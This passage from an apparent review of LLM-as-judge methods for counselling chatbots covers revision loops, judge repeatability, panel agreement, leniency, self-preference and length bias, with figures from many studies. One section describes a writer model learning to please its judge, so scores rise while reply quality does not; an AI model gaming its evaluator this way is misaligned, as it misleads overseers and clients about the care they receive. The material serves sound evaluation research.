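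The table probably overstates what a counselling service would gain. These models wrote their first answers without seeing the checklist, so some of the improvement came from learning what the task required. A counselling model usually has the principles in its prompt from the start. GPT-4.1 also supplied the feedback and judged whether the revised answers passed, so the models were revising their answers to fit any mistakes it made as a judge.

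Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report more favourable results for models working without help. They asked five models to reconsider their own answers and found that the benefit depended on how easily a model could check them. On logic puzzles with easily checked solutions, the second attempt removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

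On harder reasoning questions, the losses could cancel the gains. In one multiple-choice set, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In a word game with no single right answer, the same model changed its clue about 99% of the time and scored worse, while the other four models improved. Stav and colleagues did not test open-ended writing.

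A model can easily check whether its counselling reply contains advice, so it should correct itself fairly well on that criterion. Judging whether the reply shows empathy is more like the word game, and a model asked to reconsider may replace one acceptable reply with another.

#### When the feedback is right and the revision still fails

Even when the judge is right to reject a reply, the revision may still be poor. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) eliminated judge errors by using requirements that a simple program can check, such as an exact word count or a list of words to include. After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault. The 19 models could revise up to eight times.

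GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 99.8% of tasks on average, Claude Opus 5 on 99.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B on 17.4%. The models differed in how well they rewrote, as well as in their first drafts. Given the same drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B met a length requirement about five times as often as Qwen3 14B did. Size was a poor predictor of success, since Llama 3.1 8B did as well as or better than four of the seven larger systems that the researchers used online.

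With a leading model as the writer, simple revisions are close to solved, so the main concern is the judge. A service that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps for privacy, also has to test the writer, which it can do by giving it replies with known faults and correct feedback. Jiang and colleagues also found that failing models often repeated an earlier draft word for word and were much less likely to succeed after that. A program can detect such a repeat and stop the loop.

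### When the writer learns to please the judge

The loop accepts any reply the judge passes, including replies with faults the judge misses. Each extra revision gives the writer another chance to produce such a reply. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving.

The risk is probably greatest when the same model writes and judges the reply. If the model doesn't count "Have you thought about a support group?" as advice when it judges, it is unlikely to avoid the question when it writes. It may also score its own text generously, a bias that a later section covers.

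*Ψ-ARENA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this arrangement. Eight models, including GPT-4o, acted as counsellors for simulated clients. GPT-4o also played the clients, scored the sessions from the points of view of client, supervisor and counsellor, and wrote feedback on the weak replies. Each counsellor then rewrote its replies, and GPT-4o scored them again.

After the rewriting, the share of sessions in which GLM-4-Plus passed all three scales rose from 39% to 94%. Only GPT-4o's judgements support this gain. Two people with psychology training ranked 30 dialogues by four of the models and broadly agreed with GPT-4o's order, but they did not assess the rewritten replies. The gain may therefore be partly better counselling and partly a closer fit to GPT-4o's scoring.

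Zhu and colleagues found that GLM-4-Plus gained most from its own feedback, but they did not find the same for GPT-4o. GPT-4o started from a higher pass rate, so this result does not rule out an advantage from using its own feedback. *PAIR-SAFE* does not settle the question either, because Kim and colleagues do not name the model behind their judge. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to keep the writer and the questions fixed, change only the judge's model, and have clinicians rate the revisions without knowing which judge prompted them.

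A service can check whether revision improves its replies by using one judge to guide the revisions and another, ideally from a different company, to measure the results. It can also have people read a sample of replies before and after revision. If the first judge's scores rise but the readers see no improvement, the writing model is learning to raise its scores without improving its replies.

### What a few wrong verdicts do to the loop

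Even a fairly accurate judge can cause a lot of needless rewriting, because a single no triggers a rewrite. Suppose the judge wrongly answers no to 5% of the questions it should answer yes to. With ten questions and independent errors, a faultless reply has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of getting ten yeses, so the loop rewrites about 40% of faultless replies. To reduce that to 5%, the judge would have to give a false no to only about one question in 200.

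A false yes lets a fault through, so a judge that answers yes to 20% of the questions that a reply really fails will miss one real fault in five.

Now take 1,000 replies, of which 900 are faultless and 100 have one fault each:

| What happens | 900 faultless replies | 100 replies with one fault |
|---|---|---|
| The client gets the draft unchanged | 539 | 13 |
| The writer revises it and hears about the real fault | 0 | 80 |
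| The writer revises it only because of a false no | 361 | 7 |

The loop rewrites 448 replies, but the judge correctly identifies a fault in only 80 of them (18%). Seven others have a real fault, but the writer receives instructions to fix a different problem that doesn't exist. If revisions made replies worse as often as they did in the clinician's 48 pairs, the loop would harm about 75 sound replies, almost as many as the 80 whose faults the judge caught.

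Real errors are not fully independent. Several false noes may fall on the same unusual reply, which lowers the share of faultless replies that the loop rewrites. If all the false noes fell on the same replies, the share would be 5%, so the true figure lies between 5% and 40%. A service can measure it by running the judge on a few dozen replies that experienced counsellors consider sound.

One remedy is to ask each question twice and rewrite only if both answers are no. If the two answers erred independently, the false-no rate would fall from 5% to 0.25%, and the loop would rewrite only 2.5% of faultless replies. It would also catch 64% of real faults instead of 80%. That may be a good trade-off for sentence length, but for (c) the service should act if either answer is no, which would catch 96% of missing safety questions. Both calculations overstate the benefit of asking twice, because a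 judge that misreads a reply once will often misread it again.

Each extra round gives the judge another chance to pass a faulty reply, and a false yes ends the loop. Suppose the writer never fixes a fault and the judge has an independent 20% chance of missing it at each check. Over five checks, covering the first draft and four revisions, the chance that the judge misses it at least once is 67%. A reply that has failed twice on the same question should therefore go to a person, and one that fails on (c) should go to a person immediately. If nobody is available, the program can send a reply that a clinician wrote in advance, which for (c) would ask directly about safety and give a crisis line.

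## Whether a judge repeats itself and whether judges agree

Repeatability is how consistently one judge gives the same verdict when it gets the same prompt again, while agreement is how often two judges give the same verdict. A service that improves one may not improve the other. Principle (a) in the running example requires the counsellor to name the client's feeling, and "That sounds exhausting" is a borderline case. If one judge accepts it every time and another rejects it every time, both are repeatable but they never agree. If each judge accepts it in about half of its runs, neither is repeatable, and they agree about half the time by chance.

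### Why the same prompt can produce different verdicts

Some of the variation is deliberate, because a language model picks each piece of text at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most likely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

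The variation that remains at temperature zero probably comes from rounding. The computers that run the model process many users' requests together, and the grouping can affect how they round numbers. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, names this as a likely cause but did not test it.

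Ayyagari had four judges compare chatbots' answers with a reference answer, ten times each, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates may be too low, because the platform may have returned some stored answers instead of running the model again.

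The changes were concentrated in a few close cases. On one benchmark, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed on 4.9% of all comparisons, but on about 40% of those where its verdict ever changed. So its verdict changed at least once in ten runs on about one comparison in eight, and on those the runs typically split roughly eight to two or seven to three. For a counselling service, the verdicts that change are likely to be on replies like "That sounds exhausting", where the principle leaves room for doubt.

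This instability barely affected Gemini's overall results. In all ten runs, Gemini put the same chatbots in its top three and top five. For the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

#### When the model changes

Updating the judge model can also change its verdicts. When Ayyagari replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, about 5 of the 45 pairs of chatbots swapped places in the ranking. A service's average score could therefore drop when its judge is updated, even if its counsellors have done nothing differently.

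Fixing the version prevents this only while the provider still offers that version. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as well, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. A service should keep a few dozen replies and have each new version judge them before switching, so that it can tell a change in the judge from a change in the counselling.

### Why different judges disagree

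Two judges can disagree because either one gives different verdicts when run again, or because they interpret the rules differently. In the Korean rubric study, for example, some judges interpreted exceptions far more literally than others. Running each judge again doesn't remove disagreement caused by different interpretations.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured how consistently judges repeated their own marks and how closely they agreed with each other on 15 Thai bar-exam answers. Three judges marked each answer three times at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Between the three judges it was only 0.76 to 0.82, so most of their disagreement came from stable differences in how they marked rather than from noise.

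### Four judges and fifteen counselling experts

The most detailed study of repeatability in counselling is by Kiuchi and colleagues, who compared four judges with human experts on 18 simulated sessions in Japanese. Language models played both the counsellor and the client, who had a problem at work. There were six client profiles (women and men in their 20s, 40s and 60s), and each profile met three versions of the counsellor:

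- GPT-4 Turbo, told only to be a supportive and encouraging counsellor
- GPT-4 Turbo with a structured prompt, which required two reflections before each question and set the order of the questions
- Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt

Fifteen counselling experts, eleven of whom had at least ten years' experience, rated the sessions without knowing which counsellor was which. Each session received eight to ten ratings on five scales from 1 to 5, four adapted from the MITI and one for overall quality. The judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, all at their highest reasoning settings. Each judge scored every session three times on every scale, with a separate call for each score.

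Kiuchi and colleagues measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation. The last column gives the same statistic for experts, where it measures how closely different experts' scores match.

| Scale | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | .85 | .94 | .86 | .96 | .20 |
| Softening sustain talk | .66 | .38 | .33 | .46 | .03 |
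| Partnership | .92 | .95 | .90 | .93 | .26 |
| Empathy | .92 | .84 | .85 | .93 | .20 |
| Overall quality | .72 | .51 | .82 | .81 | .25 |

A judge can have a low figure in this table even if its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest figure, .33 for softening sustain talk, but it gave a 4 in all 18 ratings of the counsellor with the minimal prompt. When a judge scores nearly every session the same, even a little noise makes up most of the variation in its scores.

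The next table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the experts':

| Scale | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | +0.73 | +0.83 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Softening sustain talk | +1.18 | +1.50 | +0.93 | +0.99 |
| Partnership | +0.76 | +0.46 | −0.02 | +0.37 |
| Empathy | +0.99 | +0.69 | +0.42 | +0.62 |
| Overall quality | +1.53 | +1.93 | +1.17 | +1.37 |
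| Mean absolute difference, all scales | 1.04 | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The last row ignores the direction of each difference, so scores that are too high can't cancel out scores that are too low. This matters for Gemini's partnership scores, which were its most repeatable. They averaged 0.46 points above the experts' scores but typically differed from them by 0.92. Gemini gave the minimal-prompt counsellor 1.50 where the experts gave 2.09, and gave GPT-4 Turbo with the structured prompt 4.42 where they gave 3.20. It ranked the two in the same order as the experts but greatly exaggerated the gap between them.

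Two judges reversed the experts' ranking of two prompts on overall quality. The experts scored GPT-4 Turbo higher with the structured prompt (3.22) than with the minimal one (2.39). GPT-5.5 scored the minimal version higher, by 4.61 to 4.14, and so did Fable 5, by 4.44 to 3.97. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the two almost equally. A service that used GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 to choose between these prompts would have picked the one the experts considered worse.

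### How a judge can be stable and wrong

Gemini gave Claude 3 Opus a score of 5 out of 5 for overall quality in all 18 of its ratings, while the experts' average was 3.25. Gemini's scores were perfectly repeatable, but a repeatable judge may be applying a flawed standard each time.

The judges' reasons for each score suggest what that standard was. They often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly conversation and quick progress towards a plan, even when the counsellor had explored little of the client's emotion. The experts complained about directive advice, shallow reflection of feelings and missed chances to develop the client's own reasons for change. Some judges noticed these faults but gave them little weight. GPT-5.5 mentioned formulaic wording and limited emotional depth in some of its reasons, but still gave high scores. Claude Opus 4.8's reasons came closest to the experts' comments.

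One of the published sessions with the minimal-prompt counsellor shows how the two standards can diverge. A man in his 20s describes unreasonable demands from his supervisor. By the fifth exchange, the counsellor has suggested confiding in colleagues, contacting human resources and seeing a therapist. The remaining five exchanges are almost entirely thanks and encouragement, including "I'm cheering for you wholeheartedly!" The counsellor is warm throughout but hardly explores what the client feels or wants.

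The instructions may have contributed. The judges' prompt based the overall quality score on the counsellor's attitudes and defined a 5 as consistently accepting, empathetic, open and genuine, with an evident belief in the client's strengths. A counsellor who constantly encourages the client can come close to that description without much skill. If the experts had a broader idea of counselling quality, they and the judges were partly rating different things.

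Kiuchi and colleagues also ran three of the judges at lower reasoning settings, and these judges' scores were slightly closer to the experts' (mean absolute differences of 1.03, 1.11 and 0.57, against 1.04, 1.21 and 0.60 at the higher settings).

### How reliable were the experts?

The experts agreed poorly with one another. On four of the scales, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of .20 to .26. The experts had not trained together to apply the scales, and some were co-authors of the study. Averaging their ratings raises the reliability considerably. Kiuchi and colleagues report .79 to .84 for the average of all 15 experts, but only about nine rated each session. A standard formula, which assumes that the experts' errors are independent, gives roughly .69 to .76 for the average of nine. That is good enough to compare the counsellors, but less dependable for judging small differences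 between single sessions.

The experts' ratings of softening sustain talk, however, were unreliable. A single expert's reliability was .03, and the average of nine would reach only about .22. The experts found the simulated clients compliant, with little resistance or ambivalence, so they had little to rate. These ratings therefore cannot establish which judge ranked the sessions best on this scale.

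The judges may have scored it high simply because they applied their prompt literally. The prompt defines a 4 as the counsellor typically avoiding emphasis on the client's arguments for the status quo, which is easy when the client makes hardly any. The experts' averages were close to 3, the score trained MITI coders start from, but the prompt did not mention this default.

The gap in overall quality is harder to dismiss, because it was well above zero for all four judges, and random differences between experts make their average less precise but don't consistently lower it. The experts could all be too strict, which averaging would not reveal, but their specific complaints are easy to check against the published sessions, and in the example above they seem justified.

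### What repeated runs can fix

A judge's score can be thought of as the right score plus two errors: a fixed one that is the same in every run, and noise that changes from run to run. If the fixed error is *b*, the noise has standard deviation *s*, and the noise in different runs is independent, then the average of *k* runs has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/k

Averaging more runs shrinks only the second term. Suppose a judge scores 1.2 points too high and its runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is 1.24 points with one run and 1.20 with nine. Similarly, averaging Gemini's overall scores over three runs raised their reliability from .51 to .76, but the averages were still 1.93 points above the experts'.

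With yes-or-no verdicts, taking the majority of repeated runs can even reduce accuracy. Suppose the correct answer to a criterion question is no, but the judge answers yes in 70% of its runs. A single run is right 30% of the time, the majority of three runs about 22%, and the majority of nine about 10%. Voting makes the judge's usual answer more likely to be the final verdict, so it improves accuracy only when that answer is right.

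### What a panel of judges can fix

A panel of different models can correct an error that one judge makes every time, provided the other judges don't share it. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of replies and the majority decides:

| Errors | Majority is right | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% |

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of replies and exactly two are right on 38.4%. A majority vote therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the judges make identical errors, the second and third add cost without improving accuracy. They also make the panel look trustworthy, because it is unanimous on every reply, including the 20% it gets wrong.

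Real panels fall in between, and the evidence puts them uncomfortably close to the second row. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Three of the datasets were about inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and had 100 human answers for each item. The fourth asked which of two chatbot answers was better. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with this formula, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

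effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On the main dataset, the correlation *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7, and no number of judges could exceed 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, but a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong.

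Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two companies. This fits the results of the Korean rubric study. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The best single judge matched the panel on one of Kohli's datasets and beat it on the other three, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But identifying the best judge requires correct answers to compare it with. Some of the "errors" were on items where people disagreed with each other. None of the tasks involved counselling, so the figure of two votes may not apply to counselling.

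### One judge against a panel on replies to psychosis

Reese and colleagues made this comparison in mental health. They took 16 descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations from the clinical literature and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite them as messages from the patient. Four chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1) answered each message. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped to write seven criteria, on which a yes always marks a fault. A reply is at fault if it:

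- calls the user's beliefs delusional or a symptom, or tries to diagnose the user
- validates the delusion or hallucination
- embellishes it or gives advice in line with it
- challenges it
- fails to suggest professional help
- gives any other advice
- asks more about the beliefs or encourages the user to keep talking

Several of these have exceptions. For instance, sympathy for the user's distress does not count as validation, and talking to family does not count as professional help.

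Two people independently judged 64 replies against seven criteria, giving 448 verdicts each, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. Three language models, none of which had written any of the replies, judged one criterion per call at temperature 0. Reese and colleagues ran each model 25 times and averaged its agreement with the settled human verdicts.

| Compared with the human verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
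|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .75 |
| Qwen 32B | .68 |
| Kimi K2 | .56 |
| Majority of the three | .74 |

The best judge scored only .01 higher than the panel on 64 replies, which is too small a difference to mean much. The panel did clearly better than the average single judge, at .66. A service might therefore be safer with a panel unless it has human verdicts to compare with, in which case it can pick the best judge and avoid paying for the other two.

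Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from .51 for Gemini and Kimi to .70 for Gemini and Qwen. When judges differ in accuracy, their majority can be right less often than the best judge alone, even if their errors are independent. For example, if one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, their majority is right 86.8% of the time.

Even with voting, agreement was low on the vaguest criterion, whether the reply embellished the delusion. The panel's kappa was .34 on that criterion, compared with .97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help. Embellishment can be subtle. In the criteria's own example, a reply embellishes if it sympathises with the feeling of being watched when the user never mentioned that feeling. A clearer definition would probably help more than a fourth judge.

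The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, and agreement with them does not show that the criteria are right. Under one criterion, any challenge to a delusion counts as a fault, but the clinical guidelines that Reese and colleagues cite recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs.

### Using several runs or several judges

A service can measure repeatability with little effort by running its judge ten times on each of a few dozen replies. It should record how many verdicts ever change as well as the average rate of change, because replies with unstable verdicts are worth showing to a person. If many of those replies involve the same question, the question probably needs rewording.

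Disagreement within a panel is useful in the same way. In Kohli's main dataset, the majority was right on 63.1% of the items where any judge dissented, compared with 90.9% of the unanimous ones. People should still read a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because an error that all the judges share produces no disagreement.

For principle (c), the service should again act when any one judge answers no, instead of waiting for a majority. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of the cases in which the counsellor should have asked about safety and did not. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4% of these cases, and acting on a single no misses 0.8%. If their errors are identical, both rules miss 20%.

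## Leniency and other systematic errors

A systematic error consistently pushes a judge's verdicts in the same direction, so averaging more runs doesn't remove it. It matters most when there is a pass mark. Suppose clinicians would give a counsellor's replies an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the pass mark is 4. If the scores follow a bell curve, 16% of the replies should pass. A judge that is right on average, but whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, would pass 24%. A judge that scores every reply exactly 0.7 points too high would pass 66%.

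Systematic errors that favour certain replies over others also distort comparisons of chatbots.

### Ranking replies and using the scale

A judge can put replies in the same order as clinicians and still score them all too high. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, measure the two skills with two versions of the intraclass correlation:

consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

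absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) / n)

There are *n* items and *k* raters. MSR reflects how much the items differ from one another, MSC reflects how much the raters' average scores differ, and MSE reflects the variation left over. The second formula differs from the first only in its last term, which lowers the result when one rater scores higher than another overall.

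In the paper's illustration, human experts give five sets of replies average empathy scores of 2.1, 2.8, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.1, and a judge scores each set 0.8 higher. MSR is 1.214, MSC is 1.6 and MSE is 0. Consistency is 1.00, but absolute agreement is 1.214 / (1.214 + 0.64), or 0.65. With a pass mark of 4, the experts would pass one set and the judge would pass three. Subtracting 0.8 from each of the judge's scores would make them match the experts' scores.

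Real judges' errors are not this uniform. Consistency also falls when a judge exaggerates or understates the differences between replies, so it doesn't measure ranking alone.

### How four judges scored 10,000 replies

Badawi and colleagues applied both measures to MentalAlign-70k, which contains 1,000 single-turn conversations about mental health. Each has ten replies to the same message, one from a human and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training, who did not know where any reply came from, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. Four judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did the same. Each judge gave 70,000 scores, but the analysis left out those for its own replies. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the four judges.

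| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
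| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

The judges were most dependable on guidance, meaning whether a reply offers structure and next steps, and on informativeness. The gap between ranking and scale was clearest on empathy, where all four judges ranked the models much as the experts did but scored them 0.58 to 0.82 points too high. A service could use the judges to compare the empathy of two chatbots, but not to decide whether either deserves a 4. Even the ranking is uncertain because there were so few models to rank. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval for consistency on empathy ran from 0.43 to 0.96.

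On safety, consistency was only 0.26 to 0.69, and Gemini's interval ran from 0.08 to 0.87. The small inflation is misleading, because the experts' average of about 4.7 left a judge less than 0.3 points to add, and o4-mini added 0.25. The high scores also partly explain the low consistency, since the experts' averages for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, which left little to rank. These results give a service no grounds for relying on the judges to recognise an unsafe reply, though they don't prove that the judges can't.

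The consistency figures use each model's average over all the conversations, which cancels most of the error on single replies. Claude's informativeness scores look excellent by this measure, with a consistency of 0.92 and a bias of −0.10. But their mean squared error was 0.83, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.9 points, and an error that large must come from single replies. Some of it comes from the experts' own inconsistency, but an error of that size still makes the judge a poor check on a single reply before a client sees it.

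The judges date from 2024 and 2025, but the newer models that Kiuchi and colleagues tested were also lenient, scoring overall quality more than a point too high.

### What professionals flagged and judges passed

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 100 mental health professionals assess answers to 100 real questions from an online counselling forum. Each question had four answers, from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a therapist on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer, giving 2,000 evaluations. The professionals agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.83 depending on the scale. Nine models then judged the same answers.

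| Source of the answers | Overall quality: professionals | Overall quality: GPT-5 | Overall quality: other eight judges | Toxicity: professionals | Toxicity: nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.56 to 4.58 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 3.92 | 4.32 to 5.00 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 3.43 | 4.10 to 4.91 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Therapists | 2.60 | 3.17 | 3.73 to 4.60 | 2.56 | 1.00 to 1.05 |

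Eight of the nine judges overrated all four sources. GPT-5 rated two of them lower than the professionals did, but it overrated the therapists' answers by 0.57 points and placed them above GPT-4's, which the professionals clearly preferred. The professionals rated the therapists' answers lowest, and all nine judges overrated these answers more than any other source's. This is the worst pattern for a pass mark because it raises the scores of the answers that most deserve to fail.

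The gap on safety was wider. The professionals rated the therapists' answers 2.56 on a toxicity scale that covered harmful, stigmatising and dismissive language, where 1 means not toxic at all. Every judge gave them 1.05 or less. Li and colleagues also asked the judges to copy out any toxic sentences. Of 111 sentences that at least two professionals had marked as toxic, the best judge found three, and seven of the nine judges found none. For unauthorised medical advice, the best judge found 17 of 61 sentences. The wording of the prompt may explain part of this, because Li and colleagues asked only whether the response was toxic. A model may take that to mean abusive, whereas the professionals also objected to dismissive remarks.

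Judges still performed poorly when asked about a specific fault. In a further experiment, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six specific faults, such as recommending a particular medication or speculating about symptoms. Nine models answered them, and professionals recorded whether each of the 1,080 answers contained the targeted fault. Eight judges, given a worked example, answered the same question. None had an F1 above 0.50, a measure that combines the share of real faults found with the share of reported faults that are real.

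A judge could also be too strict. On the medication questions, GPT-4.1 reported the fault in about 49% of a new sample of answers, while the professionals had found it in about 7%. VERA-MH's judge was also too lenient in some cases and too strict in others.

### A panel near the top of the scale

*Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a panel of four judges with two psychotherapists on 35 simulated sessions, five from each of seven models. Both groups scored the simulated therapist 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria, for a maximum of 18. The psychotherapists' average scores for the seven models ranged from 11.3 to 15.3, while the panel's ranged from 15.8 to 16.8.

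The panel scored more generously than the therapists and compressed a four-point spread into one point. It ranked one model, Nemotron, second of seven, while the therapists ranked it sixth. Single ranks mean little, because the therapists' own reliability was moderate (intraclass correlation 0.45) and each average covers only five sessions. These limitations are less likely to explain the panel's higher scores, which show that a list of separate criteria does not by itself prevent leniency.

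### Readiness to answer yes

A judge can approve nearly everything and still have high overall accuracy. Calculating its accuracy separately for good and bad items reveals this leniency. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Consensus* for 14 models that judged feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The judges typically accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

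Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones would therefore be right about 91% of the time, less often than if it labelled every item valid (92.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

Both older and recent studies have found lenient judges. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated that, when effectively guessing as a judge, GPT-4 answers "correct" 69% of the time and Llama 2 70B does so 99% of the time. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the failures.

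In these tests "yes" always meant approval, so they can't separate a tendency to say yes from a tendency to approve. The difference matters when yes marks a fault. A tendency to say yes would explain why GPT-4.1 reported more medication faults than the professionals did. But it reported judgmental and apathetic answers about as often as they did, so it may instead have applied a broader definition of recommending a medication. A service can check its judge for a tendency to say yes by asking the same question twice, once with yes meaning approval and once with yes meaning a fault.

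### Preference for a judge's own model

A judge may favour replies from its own model or a related model. A high score for its own replies doesn't prove this, since the replies may be good or the judge may be lenient with everyone. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) therefore uses only the criteria that a reply fails, and measures how often the judge wrongly marks them as met. It divides this rate for the judge's own replies by the rate for replies from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no preference.

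On HealthBench's medical conversations, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54. Six of the twelve judges significantly favoured their own replies, but four were significantly harsher on them. The bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five judges, not from physicians, which probably hides some of the bias.

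Criteria on communication and emergency referrals, which counselling principles are largely about, were among the most vulnerable. Criteria that describe a fault were too, so a question such as "Does the reply contain a diagnostic term?" is safer when the judge and the writer are different models.

The evidence that models favour their own counselling replies is limited. In CounselBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored its own answers 0.61 points above GPT-4's. The other eight judges put the gap at 0.08 to 0.33, and the professionals saw almost none. That looks like self-preference, but GPT-4 showed no such tendency when it judged its own answers.

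### Length

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested whether padding improves a verdict by lengthening 23 answers with repetitive lists. Two of the three judges rated the padded version higher 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases, including length, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several of them.

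Neither test used counselling replies, and CounselBench can't supply the missing evidence because it limited every answer to 250 words. The effect could be larger in counselling, since *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that biases had more influence when answers were similar in quality, as replies from decent chatbots often are. Narrow questions should offer some protection, because extra sentences can't change whether a counsellor asked permission before advising. Extra sentences do give the counsellor more chances to name a feeling, but a reply that passes because it names one deserves to pass.

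To test its own judge, a service can add a few sentences of repeated reassurance to some replies. If the judge's answers change on questions to which the padding is irrelevant, the judge is rewarding length.

### Polished empathic wording

A fluent, warm reply might lead a judge to overrate how well the counsellor has understood the client. The inflated empathy scores in MentalAlign-70k fit this idea, as does Kiuchi and colleagues' finding that judges gave higher scores to a respectful tone. But neither study changed the wording while keeping the substance the same.

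CounselBench gives some evidence that warm wording is not the main cause of the judges' leniency. On average, the nine judges' empathy scores exceeded the professionals' by 1.33 points for Gemini's answers, 1.26 for the therapists', 0.87 for GPT-4's and 0.46 for Llama's. The professionals often criticised Gemini's answers for a lack of empathy, and they rated Llama's the most empathic. If warm wording were the main cause, Llama's answers should have gained more, although they had less room to rise. The judges seem to have overrated cold replies as well as warm ones.

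A direct test would be to add a stock phrase such as "I hear how hard this is for you" to otherwise unchanged replies. The phrase may reasonably change the judge's answer on empathy, but it should not change the answer on safety.

### Stricter instructions, examples and other judges

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to be strict. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, told a judge to be an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator" of short explanations written by four models. Most averages fell slightly, and the scores spread out more. One model's average for coherence dropped from 4.86 to 3.63, while relevance stayed at or near 5.00 for all four. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the harsher scores were more accurate. A strict judge may fail more good replies. Peng and colleagues found that a strict instruction helped one judge and harmed another.

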